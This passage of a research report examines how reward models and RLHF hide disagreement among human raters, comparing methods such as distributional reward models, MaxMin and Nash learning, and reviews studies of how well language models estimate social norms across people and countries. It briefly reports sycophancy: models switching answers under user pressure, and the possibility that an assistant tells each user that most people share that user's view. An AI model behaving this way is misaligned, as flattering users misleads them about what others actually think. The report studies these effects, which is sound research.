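Someone could accept all this and still defend the advice to phone. The utilities of 1 and 5 in the example are comparable only by assumption. In real life, nobody has a reliable way to tell whether one person's irritation at a ringing phone is five times another's pleasure in a quick chat. If a system gave more weight to people who said they felt strongly, everyone would have a reason to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves caution that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". Counting each rater's choice equally is at least easy to understand, and 60% of people in the example prefer phoning to either alternative.

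Comparing people's feelings is difficult, but a rough comparison may be enough. Replacing the advice to phone with the advice to ask lowers the utility of each member of camp 1 by only 0.2. Since camp 1 is one and a half times the size of camp 2, asking has the higher average utility as long as each member of camp 2 gains more than 0.3, or one and a half times that loss. In the example, they gain twenty times the loss. The choice between asking and texting first is much less certain, because texting first would have the higher average if camp 2's utilities were just over 20% higher.

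Pooled training doesn't always follow the majority either. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, points out that Borda count can reject an option that most people prefer. Suppose the company adds a fourth reply, which suggests waiting until the colleague is next in the office. Both camps would rather ask than wait, and camp 2 would rather wait than phone unannounced. Phoning still wins 60% of its comparisons, but asking beats the new reply every time, which raises asking's average from 50% to 67%. Asking now ranks first, even though nobody has changed their mind and 60% of people still prefer phoning to every alternative. The outcome can therefore depend on which replies the company includes.

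Transparency also requires that someone be able to see how raters were divided. Jha looked for datasets in which different groups had judged the same replies, and found that few keep each rater's answers. PRISM has only one participant per conversation, and HelpSteer2's main release has only combined scores. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) shows that combined labels can hide disagreement. In one sentiment dataset, the majority's labels agreed very poorly with the answers of around a third of the raters. When an assistant simply tells someone to phone a colleague, they don't know that the advice came from a majority decision they could object to.

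## Which training methods keep the disagreement in view?

An ordinary reward model hides disagreement because it gives each reply a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that these scores follow the Borda count, and proposed distributional preference learning as a replacement. Their model gives each reply a range of possible scores, which represents how differently people value it.

### Learning a range of scores

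In the simpler of two versions, the model outputs an average score μ and a spread σ (a standard deviation) for each reply. It treats a reply's score as a random draw from a bell curve with that average and spread. The probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is then

Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Training adjusts the averages and spreads to fit the raters' choices. The other version drops the bell curve and assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores.

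Comparisons can reveal a spread because the results for a contested reply are less predictable. Suppose a reply is compared with one whose average is two points higher and whose spread is 1. If the weaker reply also has a spread of 1, it should win about 8% of the time. If its spread is 3, it should win about 26% of the time, because some people value it highly. The wider spread should also make it lose more often to replies that are worse on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that developers read the replies with wide spreads before releasing a model.

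They first tested the method on an artificial problem with options numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its own number. Half the people valued an option of 0.8 or above at twice its number, and the other half valued it at zero. The model had no information about the two groups, but it correctly gave wide spreads to the options on which the groups disagreed.

The next test used the real comparisons from the previous section, in which raters had judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The researchers calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that the replies account for. Hidden context accounts for the rest. With the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined. The drop showed that the combined data mixed two standards, even though the data didn't record which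 standard raters had used for each pair.

To be cautious, a developer can also rank replies by a score near the bottom of their range (the 1st percentile) instead of by their average. In the version without the bell curve, this reduced the share of trick prompts on which the model preferred the harmful answer from 32% to 13%, while its accuracy at judging helpfulness stayed at 66%.

With the invented utilities in the phone-call example, the same caution would favour asking the colleague. The worst outcome of asking is 0.8, for camp 1, whereas phoning and texting first are each worth 0 to one camp. However, the model would have to learn those utilities from choices that don't reveal them. A rule based on the bottom 1% also gives a veto to any group larger than 1%. This makes sense for dangerous requests, but somebody objects to almost every point of etiquette.

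Another weakness of the spreads is that their scale isn't fixed. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying every average and every spread by the same number leaves all the predictions unchanged. A 60–40 result between two replies shows only that the difference in their averages is about a quarter of their combined spread, not whether the difference and the spread are both large or both small.

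They solve this by adding two yes-or-no labels for each reply, one for whether it clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1, and two replies each clear the high bar for half of raters. If the first reply clears the low bar for 84% of raters but the second does so for only 60%, both replies have an average of 1, but the first has a spread of about 1 and the second about 4.

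Fang and colleagues report that their reward model did better than others on four datasets in which people or AI judges disagreed. But preference datasets often lack labels that record disagreement, so the researchers derived them from other reward models and from language models acting as judges. If those models already treat camp 1's etiquette as good manners, the majority's standard will affect the measurement of disagreement too. For etiquette, people from both camps would need to provide the labels.

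A bell curve also has only one peak, so it can't represent the two peaks that two opposed camps produce. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a model whose scores can have several peaks. On replies that several people had rated, it produced multiple peaks more often when the raters disagreed more strongly. This could help developers tell two camps from a population with many different moderate opinions, even if both have the same spread.

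### Training a reward model for each group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes training a separate reward model for each group of raters. The researchers then try to protect the group that the assistant serves worst. They need to know which choices came from the same person, but they don't need to know the groups in advance. They assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrain each model on its own raters, and repeat until the assignments stop changing.

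The assistant then learns to maximise the lowest of the groups' average rewards:

max over assistants π of min over groups u of R(π, u),

where R(π, u) is the average reward that group u's model gives to the assistant's replies. As in ordinary RLHF, a penalty keeps the assistant close to its original behaviour. At each training step, the procedure finds the group with the lowest reward and adjusts the assistant in that group's favour.

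In a small experiment, 80% of simulated raters preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while MaxMin produced reviews that were positive and short. In a larger experiment, GPT-4 played raters with two opposed tastes. When the majority outnumbered the minority ten to one, a single reward model correctly predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than chance. An assistant trained on that reward model beat the original assistant 55% of the time when judged by the majority's taste and 45% when judged by the minority's. With MaxMin, the figures were 57.5% and 60%.

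The procedure sorted all the simulated raters correctly after four rounds, but each rater applied a single taste to every prompt. A real person who objects to unannounced calls may not mind reclining seats. Ten unrelated two-way disagreements would produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations of views, too many for two or three reward models to represent.

Recorded traits such as age aren't a good substitute, because the polls showed that young adults disagree among themselves about cursing. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) note in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that raters who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Developers may also need to know the size of each group. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) combines models of different communities, such as Democrats and Republicans, according to their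 shares of the population. Nobody has published comparable figures for people who like or dislike unannounced calls.

MaxMin also requires deciding which group is worst off, and people's choices don't determine that. In the phone-call example, asking is the best single reply by this standard, because it gives camp 1 a utility of 0.8 and camp 2 a utility of 4. Camp 1 counts as worse off because 0.8 is less than 4, so an assistant that can vary its replies best meets the objective (ignoring the penalty) by recommending a call 76% of the time and asking 24% of the time. Both camps then average 0.95, although camp 2 strongly objects to the calls.

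The result changes if each camp's favourite reply is scored zero and the others are scored by how far they fall short of it. For calling, texting first and asking, camp 1's utilities become 0, −1 and −0.2, and camp 2's become −5, 0 and −1. Everyone would still make the same choices, but the assistant would now never recommend an unannounced call. It would suggest texting first 44% of the time and asking 56%. Reward models trained on comparisons learn only the differences between scores, so the data can't show where each group's zero should be.

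Other researchers go further and estimate a reward for each person. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that treat each person's reward as a mixture of a few shared components. These methods need only a handful of a person's choices to estimate the mixture. They suit someone who is strict about phones but relaxed about seats better than methods that assign each person to a fixed group. But like other kinds of personalisation, they leave out the preferences of other people affected, such as the colleague who answers the call.

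### Matching the vote without sorting people

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues train a small collection of reward models without using groups or rater identities. Each model has a weight, and the combined weight of the models that prefer a reply should match the share of raters who prefer it. In the phone-call example, one model with a weight of 0.6 could rank calling first, then asking, then texting, while another with a weight of 0.4 could rank them in the opposite order. Together they would reproduce every 60–40 split.

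The researchers train the models one at a time, each on the part of the votes that the earlier ones did not explain. On four datasets, collections of two to four models often matched the vote shares noticeably better than any single model that only picks a winner could. Going beyond about six models brought little further improvement.

Matching the votes on pairs doesn't guarantee that the collection represents real people. Imagine five groups of equal size who rank the replies, from best to worst, as follows:

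| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call | Text first | Ask |
| 2 | Call | Ask | Text first |
| 3 | Text first | Call | Ask |
| 4 | Ask | Call | Text first |
| 5 | Ask | Text first | Call |

This population also prefers calling to texting, calling to asking, and asking to texting, each by 60% to 40%. But 40% of these people like asking best, while nobody in the original example does. A developer who has only the shares for each pair can't tell the two populations apart, and would need raters to give full rankings or pick their favourite of several replies.

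A developer must also decide how the assistant will use the collection. It could list the different answers, follow the model that suits the user, or choose a model at random according to the weights. Choosing at random would represent both camps over many conversations, but each user would hear only one rule and have no reason to suspect there was another. Halpern and colleagues themselves say mirroring the population may be inappropriate on highly contested issues.

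### What voting rules can guarantee

Any method that produces a single assistant has to combine people's preferences somehow. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should deliberately choose the rule for combining them, using social choice theory, the study of how groups can turn individual preferences into a collective decision.

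In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can have four attractive properties at once. The first three are that it always produces a consistent ranking, that it puts one option above another whenever everybody does, and that its ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. The fourth is that it doesn't always follow one particular person's strict preferences. Borda count lacks the third property because other options can affect how it ranks two, which is why adding a fourth reply changed the winner in the previous section.

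Conitzer and colleagues use an example of 23 people ranking three options to show how much the choice of voting rule matters. Borda count, instant runoff (which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places) and ranked pairs (which gives priority to the clearest head-to-head wins) each produce a different winner from the same rankings.

A voting rule's guarantees can fail when a reward model has to generalise. If every rater prefers one reply to another, Borda count ranks the preferred reply higher. But a reward model calculates all its scores from shared features of the text, so improving its fit to one comparison can worsen its fit to another. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes a proof that such a model can rank two replies in the wrong order even when the raters are unanimous. Near-identical replies can also distort the scores, and one remedy is to give them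 less weight.

Nash learning from human feedback, a newer method, does not use scores. It trains a model to reply in a way that no alternative would beat more than half the time on average. The model may have to vary its replies, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Nash learning's main guarantee concerns distortion, the measure of lost utility from the previous section. Let k measure how decisively people choose between replies. Gölz and colleagues prove that when k is large, the worst possible distortion is about k/2 for Nash learning, and that no method using one comparison per person can do better. For RLHF, the worst possible distortion is at least about k, and it has no upper limit if the developer doesn't draw the pairs for comparison independently.

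In the phone-call example, however, Nash learning makes no difference. Calling beats both alternatives by 60% to 40%, so the assistant would always recommend it, and the distortion would still be about 3.5. Adding the fourth reply, to wait until the colleague is next in the office, wouldn't change this. The method is less sensitive to which replies the developer includes, but it still can't detect that camp 2 cares more.

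### Asking raters for more than one choice

Some of the missing information is easy to collect. According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each rater are enough, under certain assumptions, to distinguish a population split into two opposed camps from one whose members are nearly indifferent.

Suppose each rater answers two questions, one about phoning a colleague to discuss a meeting and one about phoning to discuss a report. If every rater is nearly indifferent and chooses the call at random 60% of the time, a rater's two answers will match 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If instead 60% of raters always choose the call and 40% never do, each rater's answers will always match. In both cases, 60% of the answers to each question favour the call, so the developer can tell the two populations apart only by keeping each rater's answers together.

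Another option is to let raters accept or reject each reply separately, as Chua and colleagues did in Malaysia. Suppose 60% of raters accept both calling and asking, and the other 40% accept both texting first and asking. Asking, the compromise, wins with 100% approval, and nobody has to compare the two camps' feelings. This works only if raters from both camps accept the compromise.

### Asking raters what other raters will say

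None of these methods shows whether raters know that others disagree. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes two ways raters can provide evidence about a community's beliefs, by being a representative sample of the community or by being good at detecting what it believes. When a disagreement is hidden, raters may be a good sample but poor detectors, because each camp mistakes its own rule for the general one. A developer could collect the two kinds of evidence separately by asking raters which reply they prefer and what percentage of other raters they expect to agree.

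In 2004 the psychologist Drazen Prelec used such a pair of questions in the Bayesian truth serum, a way of paying people for honest answers when nobody can check them. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, set out the formula. With equal weight on its two parts, a person who gives answer k scores

ln(xₖ / yₖ) + Σ xⱼ ln(pⱼ / xⱼ),

where xⱼ is the share of people who gave answer j, yⱼ is the average share that people predicted for it, and pⱼ is this person's own prediction. The average is geometric, which means averaging the logarithms of the predictions. The first part rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted. The second is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

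Honesty is rewarded because people treat their own view as evidence about others. By the urn formula, someone who objects to unannounced calls and knows nothing else should estimate that 67% of people object. They should expect those people to make the same estimate and the other 33% to estimate that only 33% object, which gives an average prediction of about 56%. Because their own estimate is higher than that average, they should expect an honest answer to be surprisingly common and a dishonest one to be surprisingly rare.

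The "surprisingly popular" rule uses the same two questions to choose an answer instead of paying people. *Machine Truth Serum* (2019) explains that the rule picks the answer whose actual share is higher than its average predicted share, even if only a minority gave it. In an invented example, 100 people are asked whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. Sixty say yes and expect 90% of people to agree. The other 40 know that the capital is Canberra, but expect 70% to say yes because they know the mistake is common. The table compares these answers with those in the phone-call example, in per cent.

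| Question | Answer | Actual share | Average predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Sydney the capital? | Yes | 60 | 82 |
| | No | 40 | 18 |
| Are unannounced calls fine? | Yes | 60 | 60 |
| | No | 40 | 40 |

The rule correctly picks "no" for Sydney. For phone calls it produces a tie, because the two camps' errors cancel out in the average, as they did in the first section. The truth serum also produces a tie. If everyone gives their camp's average guess, camp 1 scores 0.105 for its answer and −0.105 for its prediction, and camp 2 scores 0.192 and −0.192, so both camps total zero.

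A tie is appropriate in the phone-call example because no fact about the world makes either camp's etiquette correct, and neither camp knows something the other has missed. The rule relies on such extra knowledge in the Canberra example, where the people who know the answer can also predict the common mistake.

But the tie comes from the invented figures, and real guesses would rarely produce one. If camp 2 guessed that 60% of people shared its view instead of 70%, the average predicted support for calling would be 64%, and texting first would become surprisingly popular, though that wouldn't make it better manners. With two camps, the rule favours the one whose overestimate of its own support, multiplied by its size, is smaller, so developers shouldn't use it to settle questions of etiquette.

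The predictions are still useful if developers examine each camp separately, because this shows that both camps overestimate their own size. If both camps had guessed correctly, the average prediction would also have been 60%, but each camp would have known how many people disagreed with it. Developers can't distinguish these cases from vote shares alone.

No published preference dataset seems to include raters' predictions of one another's choices. The closest example is *Social Chemistry 101*, whose workers estimated how many people would agree with a written rule of thumb but didn't compare replies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions the truth serum as a way to get honest feedback for RLHF. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) design payments for honest comparisons, but each person reports only their own choice.

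Mytsyk and colleagues applied the idea to AI models instead. They treated several answers from the same model as a group of respondents, each with a prediction of what the others would say, and used the truth serum's score as the training reward. On true-or-false questions, this reduced the rate at which the model changed its answer under user pressure from 23% to 4%. These questions had correct answers, so the result doesn't show that the method would work for manners.

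Using the serum to pay human raters would also rely on a proof that assumes everyone starts with the same expectations and differs only in their own view. This is doubtful for etiquette, because people from different families and workplaces may start with very different expectations. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses related methods to evaluate and train models, calls this kind of assumption unrealistic and proves that a large, diverse pool of participants can make up for it. A developer who only wants to detect hidden splits could skip the special payments and just ask raters for predictions, ideally after they have chosen, because the question itself suggests that others may disagree.

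### What these methods cost

Estimating how opinion splits takes more raters than identifying the majority view. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the variance of an estimated share as p(1 − p)/m, where p is the true share and m is the number of raters. For a 60–40 split, the typical error is about 28 percentage points with three raters, 10 points with 24, and 5 points with 96. Giving each of MultiPref's roughly 10,000 pairs 96 raters instead of four would require nearly a million judgements.

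Developers can save money by using large panels only for questions that seem contested. Wide spreads in a distributional reward model's predictions could help identify those questions. In the phone-call example, a panel of ten raters would miss one camp entirely only 0.6% of the time, so ten may be enough to reveal a disagreement, though not to measure it accurately.

Some of the methods also reduce raters' privacy. MaxMin's clustering, personal reward models and paired questions all require a record of which answers came from the same person. Replacing names with codes offers limited protection, because a long record of someone's manners may reveal other things about them, such as their age. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues avoid this problem with collections of reward models, which need only the vote on each pair.

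Small groups are hard to represent with any of these methods. Two percent of 500 raters is ten people, too few to train a reliable reward model. Under MaxMin, errors in that model could affect the assistant's behaviour towards everyone whenever the group appears worst off. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues prove that developers can remove the reward models that deviate most from the population without greatly worsening the match to the votes. This guards against extreme views, but it could also exclude the views of a small group whose manners differ from the majority's in many ways.

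## What do current models know about these disagreements?

Language models can estimate how appropriate Americans find an act, on average, more accurately than almost any individual American can. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, using ratings from the study of 555 Americans described earlier. Each person had rated 50 of 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus, on a scale from 0 to 9, and each scenario had received about 40 ratings. The researchers asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, to estimate every scenario's average rating.

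GPT-4.5's estimates of the scenarios' average ratings were off by 0.68 points on average and accounted for 89% of the variation between scenarios. The researchers also treated each participant's own ratings as guesses at those averages, and GPT-4.5 had a smaller error than any of the 555 participants. In a second round, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each beat between 98% and 99.5% of them.

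The models tended to make the same mistakes. All four overestimated how acceptable people find kissing at the cinema by 1.5 to 3 points, and underestimated how acceptable they find mumbling there by 2 to 3 points. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the word "mumbling" usually sounds negative, although mumbling is the politest way to talk during a film.

### Good at averages

Participants gave their own ratings, while the models predicted the group's average. The comparison therefore counts a participant's disagreement with other people as an error.

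This matters most when people are divided, because the more they disagree, the easier it is for a model to come closer to the average than they do. On the scale from −2.5 to 2.5 in an earlier section, the invented camps in the phone-call example answer 0.5 and −2.5, and their average is −0.7. Members of camp 1 are 1.2 points from the average and members of camp 2 are 1.8 points away, so a model that estimates −1.6 is closer than everyone despite being off by 0.9. In the more united population with the same average, 80% answered −0.5 and 20% answered −1.5. Nobody there is more than 0.8 points from the average, so the same estimate would be further away than everyone's answer.

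The study's own figures give a rough idea of how much they disagreed. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the ratings divided by the square root of their number. The median standard error was 0.32, so with 40 ratings the standard deviation for a typical scenario was about

0.32 × √40 ≈ 2 points.

The largest standard error, 0.53, implies a standard deviation of about 3.4, if that scenario also had 40 ratings. The largest possible standard deviation on this scale is 4.5, when half the people choose 0 and half choose 9. Some scenarios probably had large opposed groups, and a model could predict each scenario's average rating perfectly without representing those groups.

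Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate an act's appropriateness are mainly reporting what they think society's standard is. If so, the ratings are what this report calls perceived norms. The wide spread in ratings would then mean that people disagree about what the norm is, and the models' estimates would still leave out that disagreement.

A later study, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026), removed the mismatch between the tasks by asking 320 people to estimate the averages too. It compared their estimates with those of six models, and the models clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme answers, as if an act were simply right or wrong, even though the question was about an average. People who think nearly everybody shares their rule would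 be expected to answer this way, although carelessness could produce the same answers.

Averaging many people's estimates greatly improved them because people made different mistakes, but averaging several models' estimates helped little because the models made similar ones. A user who doubts one assistant's advice about manners may therefore learn little by asking another. Combining people's estimates with the models' gave the best results.

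In *LLM knowledge of social norms*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) calls the test behind the 2025 results rigged in people's favour, because typical human answers define what counts as correct. For a disputed norm, the test is instead biased against them, since the average may be an answer that nobody gives. His main objection, that knowing a norm is different from being inclined to follow it, applies in both cases. Similarly, a model could accurately estimate how people split when a researcher asks, and still recommend a single rule to a user who asks for advice.

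### Asking for two answers

Nguyen and colleagues came closer to testing awareness of disagreement. They asked 35 models whether they agreed with each claim from Whiting and Watts's study, and whether most people would.

When asked whether they agreed with a statement and whether most people would, the models gave the same answer to both questions about 90% of the time. In a person, this would suggest a false consensus effect, but it is harder to interpret in a model, whose "own" answer may be the one it has learned most people give. Most of the exceptions were sayings. For example, Claude 3 Opus disagreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but correctly predicted that most people would agree.

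Twenty-five of the 35 models scored below the median person on the measure that combines agreement with the majority and awareness of it. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, beat 64.5% of people. Differences between the tests may explain the apparent conflict with the models' success at estimating averages. Many of the 35 models were older, the claims covered far more than manners, and the scoring allowed only yes or no. If 12 of 21 people endorsed a claim, a few different respondents could have reversed the majority, so a model marked wrong may not have made a real mistake.

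The researchers also used each model to simulate a population, treating a 90% probability of answering "yes", for example, as 90% of people agreeing. They scored how far each claim counted as common sense in the simulated population and in the real one. When they split the real participants into two random halves, the halves' scores correlated at 0.60. The best model's scores correlated with people's at only 0.43, and GPT-4o's at 0.13.

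Many models assigned probabilities close to 0 or 1, so their simulated populations were nearly unanimous. For example, if a model had a 99% probability of agreeing that unannounced calls are fine, the claim's consensus score would be 0.98, compared with 0.2 in the invented population. Nguyen and colleagues think this probably comes from training models to follow instructions and suit human preferences, because that training favours a single highly rewarded answer. This fits the earlier calculation, in which raters split 60–40 but the model trained on their preferences with RLHF advised phoning in 93% of its answers.

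A model's probability of saying "yes" may reflect its confidence about what most people think, rather than its estimate of how many people would say "yes". Someone who knows that 60% of people accept unannounced calls can be 99% sure that most people do. Asking models directly for a percentage would separate confidence from the size of the majority.

Users don't seem to favor models with this kind of knowledge much either. For 24 of the models, Nguyen and colleagues compared the common-sense scores with ratings from LMArena, a website where people choose between two models' replies. The correlation was weak (0.22) and not statistically significant. People preferred a version of GPT-4 to the older GPT-3.5 about 63% of the time, although the two had almost the same common-sense score.

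### Do models expect others to agree with them?

Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, did ask for percentages. They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral the stories that Ross and colleagues had used at Stanford, such as the one about writing a term paper alone or in a group. Each model played 40 fictional students with different names, genders and nationalities.

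The researchers first let the models choose for themselves. In 12 of the 16 combinations of a model and a story, all 40 fictional students made the same choice, whereas real students had split on every story. But the models sometimes disagreed with each other. All of GPT-4's students consented to appear in a supermarket advertisement, and all of Claude's refused. A user who consulted only one of these models would have seen no sign of disagreement.

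A false consensus test needs respondents who chose each option, so Choi and colleagues then told each model which option it had chosen and asked how many people would agree. Every model showed the effect in three of the four stories, though usually more weakly than people do. In the term paper story, GPT-4's estimate was about 60% whichever choice the researchers assigned. Claude's two estimates differed by 20 points, close to the 21-point gap between the two groups of Stanford students.

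A model with an assigned choice may be imitating how a student would answer, so these results are weak evidence about what it would tell a user. But if a user's opinion can affect a model in the same way as an assigned choice, an assistant might tell someone from camp 1 that most people like unannounced calls and someone from camp 2 that most people object. Choi and colleagues didn't test this, and the newest model they used, Claude 3 Opus, dates from early 2024.

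### Differences between societies

Eriksson and colleagues tested more recent models using the Global Study of Everyday Norms. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating of each of the 150 scenarios in each of the 90 societies.

The researchers measured the size and the pattern of differences between societies separately. For size, they divided the spread of a model's 90 estimates for a scenario by the spread of the survey's 90 averages. A ratio of 1 means the two spreads match. For the pattern, they correlated the estimates with the survey's averages, which shows whether a model can tell the stricter societies from the more permissive ones. The last column of the table gives a different correlation, which measures how well each model orders the scenarios within a single society.

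| Model | Size of differences between societies (ratio) | Pattern of differences between societies (correlation) | Order of scenarios within a society (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The models can tell that laughing is more acceptable at a party than at a funeral, but they are poor at telling which societies are stricter about laughing in either setting. They understate the differences between societies by more than half. Even a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation between societies. Random error in the survey explains little of the weak correlations, since correcting for it raises them only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

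The models exaggerate the contrast between good and bad manners within a society, although they understate the differences between societies. Within a society, their ratings of different scenarios are 1.3 to 1.6 times as spread out as people's. Their ratings are also slightly stricter than people's overall, by 0.2 to 0.6 points on a scale five points wide.

The models' accuracy varies by behaviour. GPT-5's estimates of the pattern correlated with the survey at 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but at only 0.12 for using a mobile phone and 0.07 for talking. The models did better on behaviour that people call vulgar, and Eriksson and colleagues suggest that writers discuss cultural differences over such behaviour more openly. If so, models, like people, may miss the disagreements that nobody mentions. This explanation is tentative because the study covered only 15 behaviours.

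In a smaller test covering 16 societies, asking in the local language helped a little. It raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12 and removed 22% to 69% of the shortfall in the size of the differences between societies. But larger differences aren't necessarily accurate. Algerians and Saudis had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the four models reproduced the differences between them in either English or Arabic.

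When the prompt named no society, three of the models gave ratings closest to those they gave for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings were closest to those it gave for Australia, with the United States second. But these default ratings were not especially close to Americans' actual survey answers. When the default ratings were compared with the average survey ratings of all 90 societies, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th closest. A user who doesn't mention a country may therefore get something close to the model's picture of American manners, which differs from what Americans think.

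The models are also unreliable at judging how norms have changed. Eriksson and colleagues asked them to estimate ratings for today and for twenty years ago, then compared the estimated changes with the changes measured between the two international surveys. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the direction right in 65% of scenarios, but the other three did so in only 46% to 52%, less than the 56% they would have scored by always guessing that a scenario had become more acceptable. If models are as poor at distinguishing today's generations, they may not detect that a younger and an older colleague follow different rules.

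The survey's many students don't seem to explain the models' weak results. When the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about university students, its correlation with the students' answers was only 0.30, compared with 0.28 for the original question. A more basic limitation is that the test compares averages. It measures how well a model predicts differences between Swedes and Ethiopians, but not between two Swedes in the same office.

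### When people in one country disagree

*Whose Norms?* introduces a test called PACT that examines disagreement within countries. Each scenario sets a cultural norm against a personal preference, and the model being tested must choose whether to follow the norm or allow the preference. At a dinner in India, for instance, the norm is to wait for the host, but a guest would rather start while the food is hot. The norms come from two existing collections, and GPT-4o wrote most of the competing preferences.

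Two hundred people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States faced the same kind of choice. They said what they would do themselves and, separately, what would be socially appropriate, giving 4,098 answers on 63 scenarios. On average, people's own choices differed modestly from what they thought appropriate. Brazilians and Indians were more willing to depart from the norm than they thought appropriate, while Americans and South Africans were less willing.

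The researchers measured agreement as the share of people who chose the more popular option, and participants agreed least about scenarios set in their own country. One explanation is that people know many exceptions to the rules at home but have a simpler picture of foreign manners. If so, a model that learned about a country from outsiders' descriptions would tend to present that country's norms as more settled than residents do. The scenarios included many well-known customs, so the result may not apply equally to newer habits such as texting before a call.

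The models in the main comparison were GPT-5.4-mini and five small open models with four to eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). When a norm conflicted with a personal preference, Llama and GPT-5.4-mini allowed the preference most often. Mistral almost always chose the norm, even when both people in the scenario would rather have ignored it. Later training to follow instructions moved Llama towards personal preference and Mistral towards the norm. The rule a model gives a user can therefore depend on the developer's training choices as well as on what people think.

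How often a model agreed with the majority was a poor guide to how well it reproduced the split between people. Qwen often chose the option that most people would choose for themselves, but it was among the worst at matching the share who chose it. In the phone-call example, a model that always accepts the unannounced call agrees with the majority every time but overstates the share of people who accept it by 40 points.

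The researchers also checked whether models' answers varied more on the scenarios that divided people. They asked each model to answer as people of different countries, ages and genders, and compared the variation in its answers with the variation in people's. The highest correlation, for GPT-5.4-mini, was only 0.24.

That result may partly reflect the method. Age and gender made little difference to the participants' answers, so a model that had learned that 40% of Britons object to something, but not which ones, would have no basis for answering differently as a younger or an older Briton. The forced choice also prevented models from saying that people were divided or suggesting that the guest ask the host. Larger models showed broadly the same pattern when choosing between norms and preferences, but the comparison with people's uncertainty relied mainly on small models.

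### Predicting who will be offended

An assistant may correctly identify that people disagree about a rule but still misjudge what happens when someone breaks it. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) describes a test in which models predict how the person who broke a norm, and others with closer or more distant ties to that person, will feel and respond. The people who gave the comparison answers often disagreed with each other, but their combined results were stable.

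Models with similar overall scores could make opposite mistakes. Some predicted reactions that people didn't expect, while others missed reactions that people did expect. For phone calls, the first kind of model would warn a user about offending colleagues who don't mind, and the second would let the user annoy colleagues who do. Predictions of people's behaviour also became much less accurate as social distance grew. This is a problem for etiquette advice, because people usually know how their close friends will react and need help with everyone else.

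### Supplying the norm with the question

If models don't know local norms, developers can try to supply those norms with each request. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between two models. The first reads the request and writes down relevant norms, and the second uses them to answer. For instance, when a user asks for advice about sunscreen, the first model can add a local expectation about clothing, and the second can mention it in the reply.

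The researchers tested this on 483 questions, each paired with a norm that a good reply should reflect. A small model answering alone mentioned the relevant norm in 52% of its replies. With norms from an untrained helper, the figure rose to 73%, and training the helper raised it to 77%. Most of the improvement came from having a model write out the norms before answering. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the helper, without any special training, the figure was 84%.

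Zhang and colleagues also asked two people to judge replies to 50 of the questions. The judges scored the trained helper at 73% and an untrained helper that had seen three examples at 75%, a difference well within the margin of error. The method improved all fourteen models that the researchers paired with the trained helper, but larger models generally gained less.

This approach could make things worse when a disagreement is hidden. The researchers built the helper's training data from PACT's statements of cultural norms and left out the competing preferences. If a user asks about phoning a colleague, such a helper might generate the norm that people should text first, and the second model would repeat it as the local rule. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no reliable measure of confidence and no way to resolve conflicting norms. They also warn that it could make a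 country look culturally uniform, and recommend letting users challenge the norms it produces.

One of their measures would penalise a reply for mentioning both preferences. It calculates the share of norms in a reply that match the reference. If the reference rule is to text first, a reply that gives only that rule scores 100%. A reply explaining that some people prefer a text and others a call scores 50%, although it would be more accurate in a divided office. Developers who want assistants to acknowledge disagreement would need references that include more than one rule.

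### What the newest models have yet to show

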